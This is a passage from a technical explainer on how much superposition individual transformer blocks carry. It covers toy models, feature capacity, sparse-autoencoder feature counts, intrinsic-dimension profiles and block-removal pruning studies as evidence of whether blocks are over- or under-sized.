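# How Much Superposition the Blocks of a Large Network Carry, and What It Says About Their Size

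## Superposition, transformer blocks and what too large or too small means

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of the network's activations (the numbers that a layer produces for a given input). A layer that produces 768 numbers has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. It can carry more features if their directions overlap, provided that a later step can tell the features apart. This overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add when one feature is read.

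A large language model is a stack of blocks, often dozens of them, and designers usually make them all the same size, though they may not all need to be. If some blocks represent many features in few dimensions while others have more dimensions than they need, the amount of superposition might show where a model has too few parameters and where it has too many. It is an open question how much superposition varies between the blocks of a large model, and whether that variation would indicate anything about size.

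### Inside a block

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each block has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, and each sublayer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) studies a model small enough to describe completely, with 67 million parameters, four blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Attention moves information between positions. Three matrices, Q, K and V, turn the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each split among six heads with 128 numbers per head. Each head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into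 weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, O, turns the output of all six heads into a vector of 768 numbers, which the sublayer adds to the residual stream.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives an example from a deeper model. At layer 9, one part of the Q matrix responds to residual-stream features for technology and car companies, and a matching part of the K matrix responds to features for devices and technology. Together they produce an attention pattern between tokens with these features.

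The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. In the 67-million-parameter model, its up matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, called neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and the down matrix turns the result back into 768 numbers. In each block, Q, K, V and O together have about 2.4 million weights, and the up and down matrices have about 4.7 million. A block therefore has roughly 7.1 million parameters, two thirds of them in the MLP, and the four blocks have about 28 million of the model's 67 million. Most of the rest are presumably in the table that turns tokens into vectors. The rank of a matrix, meaning the number of independent directions it acts on, is at most its smaller dimension, which is 768 for all six matrices.

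Features can therefore share dimensions either in the neurons of a single block or in the residual stream, which is common to all blocks. A feature that the first block wrote to the residual stream may still be there at the fourth, so when the stream is crowded after a given block, that block is not necessarily the cause.

The two sublayers may also have opposite effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked the effective rank of the residual stream, roughly the number of directions its vectors spread over, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three question-answering datasets. At the network's bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The signs were the same in all six combinations of model and dataset, though the confidence intervals run from about 1% to above 10%. Effective rank does not count features, but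 a single figure for a whole block can still hide two changes that partly cancel.

### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1, so a high S means sparse features, ones that are rarely active. The network has to squeeze the n numbers through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then restore them:

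encoder: h = Wx

decoder: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters assign to feature i.

If we substitute the encoder into the decoder, output i before the ReLU equals ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, plus (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ for every other feature j, plus the bias bᵢ. The first term is the signal, and the (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ terms are interference. The interference terms are all zero only if wᵢ is orthogonal to the direction of every other active feature, which cannot hold for all features once n exceeds m.

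Now suppose only one feature is active. Its own output is roughly right, and the interference falls on outputs that should be zero. The ReLU removes any negative interference. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removes that too, although the bias also shrinks the true signals a little. Interference becomes a real problem when several features with overlapping directions are active on the same input, which is rare when features are sparse.

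Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the point with colours. They place red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red (a third of full red) lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder could tell them apart. If inputs may mix at most two of the three primaries, the salmon never occurs and every remaining point corresponds to only one colour. Sparsity therefore lets two dimensions represent three primaries, but it excludes mixtures of all three, including white.

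The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One option is to store the first feature and drop the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other is to point them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the decoder reads the first feature from positive h and the second from negative h. This fails only when both features are active, and it then gets both wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives an error of 0.05, and sharing the dimension gives 0.005. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this example and notes that guessing the dropped feature's average would bring the first error slightly below 0.05, which is still much larger than 0.005.

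Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features of declining importance in 5 dimensions. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the 5 most important features and ignored the other 15. With a ReLU, it did the same when features were dense, but began to represent more than 5 as they became sparser. This started with the less important features, which the network first arranged in opposite pairs.

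A feature can be ignored, share a dimension, or have a dimension of its own. To see how a feature moves between these states, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's, and the share of inputs on which features were active from 100% to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The borders between the three states were sharp. A calculation shows that, at least in this case, this is because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two curves cross.

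Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main model also only stores and retrieves features, whereas a transformer block has to compute new ones, which is harder to do with the same dimensions.

### How features divide up a dimension

A fraction of a dimension sounds like a loose metaphor, but it has an exact definition. The capacity of feature i is

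Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. The numerator is the squared overlap of the direction with itself, and the denominator adds its squared overlaps with all the others. A feature at right angles to every other has capacity 1. The formula comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*; Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of feature dimensionality.

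The two opposite features in one dimension, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, each have capacity 1/2, because the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1 for both.

Five features can also share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two. The dot products are 0.309 and −0.809, with squares of about 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, which gives each feature a capacity of 2/5. Both arrangements appeared in the trained toy networks.

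The capacities add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, which is the number of dimensions available in each. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed that number. The total can reach this limit without superposition, since the capacities of two features at right angles in a plane also add up to 2. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't show how crowded the features are, which depends on how many of them share the total capacity.

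Treating capacity as a budget also explains the jump between states. In the analysis of Scherlis and colleagues, the loss is lowest when a little extra capacity would reduce it equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if, even then, extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this common amount, and it gets none if even the first increment would reduce the loss by less. With dense features, each increment of capacity reduces the loss by more than the last, so giving one feature the whole dimension is always better than sharing it. Sharing is better with sparse features because their returns diminish.

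In their own toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squares, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3 (kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values). A feature that is active with probability p, and then uniform on an interval around zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so it can share once it is active on fewer than 60% of inputs. When features are active on 50% of inputs, they share if their importance is between 77% and 100% of the level needed for a full dimension. At 5%, the range is about 6% to 100%. As importance increases, the change to a full dimension is abrupt for dense features and gradual for sparse ones, so the borders are not sharp everywhere.

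The common level is also the rate at which the loss would fall if the layer had more dimensions. A layer where this rate is high is short of room in this sense. One can calculate the rate in a toy model, but not from the capacities alone, because it also depends on how much each feature matters to the loss.

### Polysemantic neurons and packing degree

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic and originally proposed superposition to explain them. A simple pen-and-paper example can show that a block full of polysemantic neurons is not necessarily short of dimensions.

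If two features are stored along the two axes of a plane, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so each is polysemantic. There are still only two features in two dimensions, however, and the directions are still at right angles, both capacities are still 1, and rotating back restores the original without loss. In the residual stream, individual coordinates mean little, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. The neurons of an MLP are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons.

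Polysemantic neurons can also arise without rotation or a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and co-authors in which random initial weights placed several features on one neuron, even though there was a neuron for every feature, and regularisation or noise kept them there. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) likewise finds polysemantic neurons in networks with fewer features than neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from each cause.

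For this reason they define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The packing degree is the number of features in the largest such set divided by the number of dimensions. It cannot exceed 1 if the directions are all at right angles.

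The packing degree is meaningful only once three things are fixed: the type of decoder, how the features are distributed, and how much error is acceptable. For the two opposite features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) on each feature. If the acceptable shortfall is 0.1, both features qualify as long as each is active on no more than one input in eleven, and the packing degree is 2. With a linear decoder, the best possible R² is 1/2 however sparse the features are, so neither feature qualifies and the packing degree of the same weights is 0. Two blocks can be compared on this measure only if all three choices are the same for both. In a trained language model, the feature directions are also unknown and have to be estimated before the packing degree can be calculated.

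### Too large and too small

In learning theory, "over-parameterised" usually describes a whole model that has more parameters than training examples, so it can fit its training data exactly in many different ways. A single block is called over-parameterised if one could make it smaller without raising the loss much. It is under-parameterised if adding parameters to it would lower the loss more than adding the same number elsewhere in the model.

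The two senses are independent. A language model trained on far more tokens than it has parameters is not over-parameterised in the usual sense, but it may still contain a block that would work as well at half the size. A model that is huge for its dataset may have one block that limits all the others.

A block can be both over-parameterised and under-parameterised, because the first term compares it with a smaller version of itself and the second compares it with the other blocks. In a generously sized model, it might be possible to trim every block a little, and one of them would still be the best place to add parameters. Evidence for one label is therefore not automatically evidence against the other.

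"Make it smaller" is also ambiguous. It can mean removing weights from a trained block or training a new model with a narrower block. If training spread a small computation across all the available width, a block could perform badly after weights are removed even if it was wider than necessary.

Idle parameters alone are also poor evidence of waste. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the observation that networks do not seem to use all their parameters on every input. Some weights respond only to directions in which the current activations have no component, and others feed neurons that the nonlinearity has switched off. A weight that is idle on one sentence may be indispensable on the next, and this sparse use makes superposition possible.

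Researchers measure how fully a block is used in three main ways. The first is to count the features in its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a wide one-layer network that rebuilds the activations from a few active units. The second is to count the mechanisms in its weights by parameter decomposition, which splits the trained matrices into simple parts. Bushnaq and colleagues want as few of these parts as possible to matter on any one input. The third is to remove the block and record how much the loss rises. Both definitions are stated in terms of loss, which only the removal test measures, but that test deletes a block, while the definitions are about resizing one. Judging whether a block is too large or too small from a count of features or mechanisms requires a further argument about how much adding parameters would reduce the loss.

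## Counting features in each layer's activations

Superposition is defined by comparing the number of features in a layer's activations with the number of dimensions, so the most direct way to measure it is to estimate the first number and divide it by the second. Later blocks can use only what earlier blocks have left in the residual stream, and a feature that a block's weights could compute takes up no room there if real text never triggers it. The residual stream has the same width after every block, so counts at different depths are divided by the same number of dimensions.

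Feature directions are hard to count because they may outnumber a layer's dimensions. Effective rank cannot count them all in that case, because it never exceeds the layer's width. The capacity formula from the toy models requires the direction of every feature. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, adapted the formula to each layer of a four-layer network trained on artificial functions, and noted that there is no standard way to do so. A pattern that was clear in the first layer disappeared in deeper ones, and the values depended strongly on a setting that rescales the network's output.

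An older approach uses sparse probes, small classifiers that predict a named property of the text, such as its language, from only a few neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used them in case studies that found many examples of polysemantic neurons in early layers. It also examined how cleanly "context neurons", which track the kind of text, respond to a single property. But polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. Probes also can't give a total count of features, because they only test for properties chosen beforehand. Linear probes can miss features that only a nonlinear decoder can read, so Shi and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show that a feature is absent. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of properties, and most recent attempts to count features rely on them.

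### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from the activations themselves. Let x be a layer's activations on one token, a list of N numbers. The SAE turns x into a longer list z of D numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

decoder: x′ = W_dec z

Column i of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activation space, and zᵢ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. Researchers call the D directions together the dictionary, and D its width. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

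‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Without the second term, the penalty on latent activations, an SAE with two latents per neuron could reach zero error by copying the neuron's positive values into one latent and its negative values into the other. We would then learn nothing about the features. The penalty raises the loss for this kind of copying. Suppose a feature of strength 1 points halfway between two neurons. Latents aligned with the neurons need an activation of 0.71 each to rebuild it, or 1.41 in total, while a latent that points along the feature needs only 1. The loss is therefore lower when latents point in directions that often occur on their own, as we would expect sparse features to do.

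The penalty also shrinks the measured strength of features. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 rebuilds a feature of strength a, the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2 rather than z = a. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.95, and a feature weaker than 0.05 comes out as 0.

If a column doubles in length and its latent halves, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls, so training could keep lowering the loss without finding anything new. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a version of the loss that prevents this by multiplying each latent by the length of its column. Any count based on the size of the activations needs a similar convention, because rescaling could otherwise change the count.

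Other SAEs set the sparsity directly. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K largest latents on each token (here 50), set the rest to zero and minimise only the reconstruction error. At the three depths where they compared the two types in detail, the Top-K SAEs cut the number of active latents from around 150 to 50 and reconstructed the activations as well or better. K started at 4,096 and fell to 50 over the first tenth of the training steps, because otherwise some latents stayed inactive for much of the run.

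Three numbers describe how well an SAE works. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. The third is the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, which measures what Shi and colleagues call functional substitution. An SAE can do well on this measure even if its latents are not the units the model computes with. Researchers also report dead latents, which never activate on a large sample of text.

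### From latents to an effective feature count

The simplest count would be the number of latents that ever activate, but it gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight the latents by use instead. They run the SAE over a sample of text, add up each latent's activation over all tokens s, and divide by the total for all latents:

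pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢ,ₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼ,ₛ|

A latent gets a large share pᵢ by firing often, strongly or both. The shares add up to 1, like probabilities, so they have a Shannon entropy, which is high when they are even and low when a few latents dominate:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The effective feature count is F = e^H, and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, the number of effective features per neuron. The exponential converts the entropy into a count, so if n latents have equal shares, H is ln n and F is n.

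Suppose a layer with two neurons has four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, or about 1.21, which gives F ≈ 3.4 and ψ ≈ 1.7. With equal shares, the same four latents would give F = 4 and ψ = 2.

Entropy is one of a family of counts that ecologists use to express how many species a habitat effectively has. Another, the participation ratio, is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares, which gives rare latents less weight. The two counts can rank layers differently. A layer with the four unequally used latents above has a higher count than a layer with three equally used ones by entropy (3.4 against 3), but a lower count by participation ratio (2.9 against 3). Bereska and colleagues prefer entropy for its mathematical properties, such as the count changing only slightly when the shares change slightly.

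They describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the observed features without interference, and so read ψ above 1 as superposition. Taken literally, this is too strong, because four features need four dimensions for their directions to be at right angles, however unequally the network uses them. If the four features have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, F is about 1.8. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would then be 0.9, which on this reading means no superposition, even though four features share two dimensions.

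The formula also omits the reconstruction error, so F, unlike the packing degree, includes every active latent in proportion to its use, even if the SAE reconstructs the layer badly. Bereska and colleagues accept that ghost latents, which play no part in the model's computation, can inflate the count and that poor reconstruction can deflate it. They advise using the measure to compare networks or layers under identical settings, not as a literal count.

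### Tests on networks with known features

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features and 5 neurons. The share of inputs on which a feature was zero ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the models ran from almost no superposition to a great deal. The weights of a toy model show directly how its features overlap, which gave a reference value for each model. Bereska and colleagues then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation samples and calculated ψ from the SAE alone.

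The two sets of values correlated at r = 0.94 ± 0.02. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed the same test, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the true values were between 1 and 4. The new measure remained stable over most settings of λ, dictionary width and model size. It became less accurate when λ was extremely high and when the dictionary was either too small to hold the features or so large that latents began to split.

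A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that the measure ranks these networks correctly. It is weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled. The toy models also have a single bottleneck, so the test doesn't cover comparisons between the layers of one deep network, which a profile by depth requires.

Bereska and colleagues also tested whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. They used a network with 64 hidden neurons and a task with a limited number of useful features. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal selecting one group, and the network had to tell whether that group held an odd number of ones. The SAEs had 32 to 1,024 latents. With λ at 0.1 or above, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. With λ at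 0.01, the count kept rising, which they attribute to single features splitting into several latents. The count therefore levels off only if the sparsity penalty is strong enough, and it may not do so in a language model even though it did on this small artificial task.

Bereska and colleagues' most relevant result for the size of a layer comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some were compiled from a program, with 45 dimensions, and others learned the task from examples. The researchers forced the activations through fewer and fewer dimensions. The effective count settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, far below 45. Performance held until the number of dimensions reached the effective count, then declined and collapsed. In this case, the effective count matched the number of dimensions the task needed, and the rest were spare.

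However, these networks never went above ψ = 1. Bereska and colleagues think this is because the tasks use their features on nearly every input, and without sparsity the interference does too much damage. The count therefore matched the necessary width in a case without superposition. When features are sparse, a network can work well with fewer dimensions than effective features, so the count no longer gives the necessary width.

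The count also changes with training. In a small network learning addition modulo 53, the count fell sharply when the network stopped memorising examples and began to solve new ones. In other networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the count, while adversarial training raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

### A profile of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to only one trained language model, Pythia-70M, which has six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each, 64 times the width, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every block. The text was 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection, cut to at most 512 characters each.

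The number of effective features was highest in MLP outputs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in attention outputs. The count rose in the early layers, fell through the middle ones, then rose again and fell before the output. It peaked at MLP 1, in the second block.

Bereska and colleagues give exact figures only for this peak, and the figures conflict. In their text, about 21,000 latents activate at MLP 1 and the effective count is 5,600, or 11 per dimension. In their chart caption, the peak is 10,000 features, or about 20 per dimension. They do not explain the difference. Both figures imply heavy superposition, but they differ too much to show how far MLP 1 exceeds the other layers.

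The denominator in the MLP's "per neuron" figure is 512, the width of its output. Inside the MLP there are four times as many neurons, and dividing by these 2,048 would give between 3 and 5 effective features per neuron. The attention output and the residual stream are also 512 wide, and dividing by 512 at all three sites doesn't affect their ranking.

The toy validation doesn't fully cover this case either. Bereska and colleagues checked that the counts for Pythia stopped changing as they added passages, but they used only one dictionary width, so they didn't test whether the counts level off as the dictionary widens, as they did on the bit task. The MLP result is still interesting because they measured attention and MLP outputs on the same text with dictionaries of the same width. They think it fits the common view that MLPs store knowledge and attention moves it around.

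### Intrinsic dimension in larger models

For larger models, there is a different kind of profile, which measures intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying within the set. For example, a curve in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

One can estimate the dimension of a set of points from the distances between them. If the points are evenly scattered on a flat sheet, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r², and in d dimensions it grows as r^d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore requires a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. On a line, a point's twentieth neighbour is about twice as far away as its tenth. In a plane it is about 1.41 times as far, and in ten dimensions only about 1.07 times. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence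 of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, fitted d to ratios of this kind and checked that the result was stable over a range of neighbourhood sizes.

They studied five models from different families (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the residual-stream vectors for the last token in 20-token passages from three collections of text. It was on the order of 10 at every layer. In four of the models, it rose around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. All five models had another peak near the last layer, which was lower than the first except in OLMo.

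This profile reflects what the models learned from language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low throughout, and in Pythia the profile grew and sharpened during training. Passages that were close neighbours at the input were no longer close at the peak, and the peak layers were the first to do fairly well on tests of syntax and meaning. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the early phase takes up fewer layers as training continues, so a model's architecture does not fix the depth at which it does this work.

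Intrinsic dimension is closer to the number of features that vary independently in one context than to the total number of features in the layer. Suppose a layer has 100 features at right angles to each other, and exactly one is active at a time, with varying strength. The activations then form 100 separate rays. Near almost any point they vary along only one direction, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the layer uses 100 dimensions. Similarly, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an intrinsic dimension of 10 can use many more than 10 of them. A peak in intrinsic dimension could mean that more features are active together, even if the total stays the same.

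### Autoencoders at every layer

Suites of SAEs that cover a whole model can be compared more directly with the Pythia-70M profile. He et al. trained 256 of them on Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of its 32 layers at two dictionary widths, about 32,000 and 131,000 latents. Three of the sites are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For the fourth, they trained transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

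Every layer has the same dictionary widths and the same K, so differences between layers do not come from these settings. But because width and sparsity are fixed in advance, they do not measure how many features a layer has or how many are active at once. Only reconstruction quality can vary freely. If 50 latents reconstruct one layer worse than another, that layer may have more features active at once, it may have features that are not straight directions, or its SAE may have trained less well.

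He and colleagues report the results mainly as charts, with close-ups of the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23. Explained variance is similar at all three layers, with charts that run from 0.64 to 0.71 at layer 7, from 0.68 to 0.73 at layer 15 and from 0.68 to 0.76 at layer 23. Judged by the rise in the model's loss, the SAEs do much worse late in the model. Those charts run from 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, from 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15 and from 0.30 to 0.54 at layer 23.

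However, the rise in loss depends on more than the layer. At layer 15, with the same number of active latents, the wider Top-K SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 on chat text in the version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions. He and colleagues suggest that predictions on the chat text are less sensitive to errors in the activations. An error of a given size may also raise the loss more at some layers than at others.

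*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses SAEs on the residual stream, but its reconstruction error varies much more with depth. For each layer, the study uses the trained SAE with an L0 closest to 100. On its prompts, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. About 100 latents therefore capture nearly all the variance at layer 0 and about half at layer 22. These prompts come from a few specific tasks, so general text might give a flatter profile, as it does for the three Llama layers.

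The number of dead latents does not reliably show whether a layer has fewer features than its dictionary can hold. He and colleagues guided training towards having about 10% of latents not fire once in 100,000 tokens, so their count partly reflects that target. The count also depends on the sparsity setting. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that dead latents became more common on the same data when L0 was as low as 15. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely for the test to detect. Not every latent that fires can be named as a feature, either. When He and colleagues inspected a sample from layers 7, 15 and 23 by hand, about 10% showed no recognisable pattern.

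### Comparing the profiles

The effective count in Pythia-70M and the intrinsic dimension in the larger models both peak in the first half or the middle of the network, then rise again later. Bereska and colleagues cite earlier intrinsic-dimension studies that found the same humped shape. This pattern is some evidence, though not strong, that the middle of a network holds a richer representation than its ends. Six blocks provide few points for judging a shape, and the peak in Pythia-70M is in an MLP output, whereas the intrinsic dimension describes the residual stream.

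MLP 1 has the highest effective count in Pythia-70M, yet in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* the first layer is the easiest to rebuild. Both could be true of the same network, because near the input the residual stream still mostly encodes the identity of the current token. A dictionary needs many latents to cover a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but only a few to rebuild the one token at each position.

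A layer with a very large number of features that rarely occur together may have less interference than a layer with fewer features, many of which are active at once. The effective count adds up feature use over the whole sample of text, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. To find the layers that are short of dimensions, one would need to measure at least the total number of features, the number active together and the resulting error.

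The conflict is harder to resolve in the later layers. Cheng and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B, and He and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers and the same width. The main peak in intrinsic dimension is mostly over by layer 20, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increases the loss far more at layer 23 than at layer 7. If the extra loss came from more crowded features, the fullest layer would differ between the two measures. If it came from greater sensitivity to errors near the output, there would be no conflict. The similar explained variance at the three depths fits the second explanation better, but neither study tests it.

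The evidence also covers a limited range of sizes. The entropy-based count exists for only one language model, which has 70 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues found the peak in intrinsic dimension in a smaller and a larger Pythia model as well, so it is not limited to models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues, the only SAE suites that covered every layer were their own and Gemma Scope, which is for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were much wider, with up to 16 million and 34 million latents respectively, but each covered a single depth, so they don't show how the number of features changes from layer to layer.

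The figure of 11 or 20 features per dimension may not hold for larger models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) suggests that larger models compress their features less, which could explain why the representations of different models become more alike with size. This is an interpretation, not a measurement, but if it is correct, Pythia-70M compresses its features more than the models in which block size matters most.

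## Judging a block by what its removal costs

Counting a block's features or mechanisms does not show how much the model would lose without it, because a few features might be indispensable while many barely affect the predictions. The strongest argument for ignoring features is that an over-parameterised block is defined only in terms of size and loss, and one can measure the loss after removing the block. If the model does as well as before, the block had more parameters than the model needed, regardless of what they represented.

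This test also avoids several choices that affect a feature count, such as dictionary width and the strength of the sparsity penalty. It takes little enough compute to use on large models. Researchers have run it on a model with 70 billion parameters, a thousand times as many as Pythia-70M has.

### Measuring a block's contribution

Deleting a block is simple because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at one token position before block i, and let fᵢ(xᵢ) be everything that the block's two sublayers add to it:

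xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + fᵢ(xᵢ)

To delete the block, researchers leave out fᵢ(xᵢ) and pass xᵢ straight to the next block. The cost of removal is

Δᵢ = L(model without block i) − L(full model)

where L is the average loss on next-token prediction. Many studies report perplexity instead, which is e^L, or a benchmark score. The cost has two parts: the model loses what the block wrote, and every later block receives an input unlike its inputs during training. A short round of further training, often called healing, can reduce the second part.

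Two cheaper measures need only a run of the full model. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, compare the direction of the residual stream before and after the block. Their Block Influence score is

BIᵢ = 1 − average of (xᵢ·xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a block that doesn't turn the stream scores 0. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle itself, divided by π, and also compares streams several blocks apart. It measures the angle only at the last token of each passage, the only position that depends on the whole text.

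The other cheap measure is the size of the block's update relative to the stream:

rᵢ = ‖fᵢ(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

If the update is at right angles to the stream, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). An update half as long as the stream then gives a Block Influence of about 0.11, and one a tenth as long gives about 0.005. An update that points along the stream makes it longer without turning it, so r is positive but Block Influence is 0.

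Neither of these measures uses the loss, so they can only predict how much removing a block will harm the model. Men and colleagues found that removing blocks with higher Block Influence generally did more harm. They also found that in the last block of Llama-2-7B, the MLP mattered much more than the attention sublayer. Removing the whole block raised perplexity on a sample of books from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only the MLP raised it to 12.35, while removing only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. Testing only the whole block would not have shown that the model could nearly do without that attention sublayer.

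### The pruning results of 2024

Gromov and colleagues worked with seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 blocks. For each n, they deleted the n consecutive blocks across which the residual stream changed direction least. They then fine-tuned ("healed") the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny fraction of the more than 2 trillion tokens Llama 2 was originally trained on.

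On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as blocks were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after about 45% to 55% of the blocks were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved the scores only modestly. The blocks that changed the direction of the residual stream least were mostly deep ones, though never the last. Deleting the deepest blocks except the last worked about as well as choosing blocks by this measure when the model was healed afterward, but badly without healing.

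Men and colleagues deleted roughly the quarter of blocks with the lowest Block Influence from two Llama-2 and two Baichuan2 models, without retraining. The pruned models kept between 85% and 92% of their original average score on 13 benchmarks. Llama-2-13B lost 10 of its 40 blocks, and its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's introduction, or to 54.7 according to the results table.

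These averages somewhat understate the damage from removing blocks, because they include benchmarks on which the full Llama-2-7B does no better than guessing. It scores 33% on one with three possible answers and 50% on one with two, so removing blocks could hardly lower those scores. On XSum, which requires the model to write a summary, its score fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Benchmark scores can also remain stable while the loss rises. Men and colleagues removed blocks from a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision:

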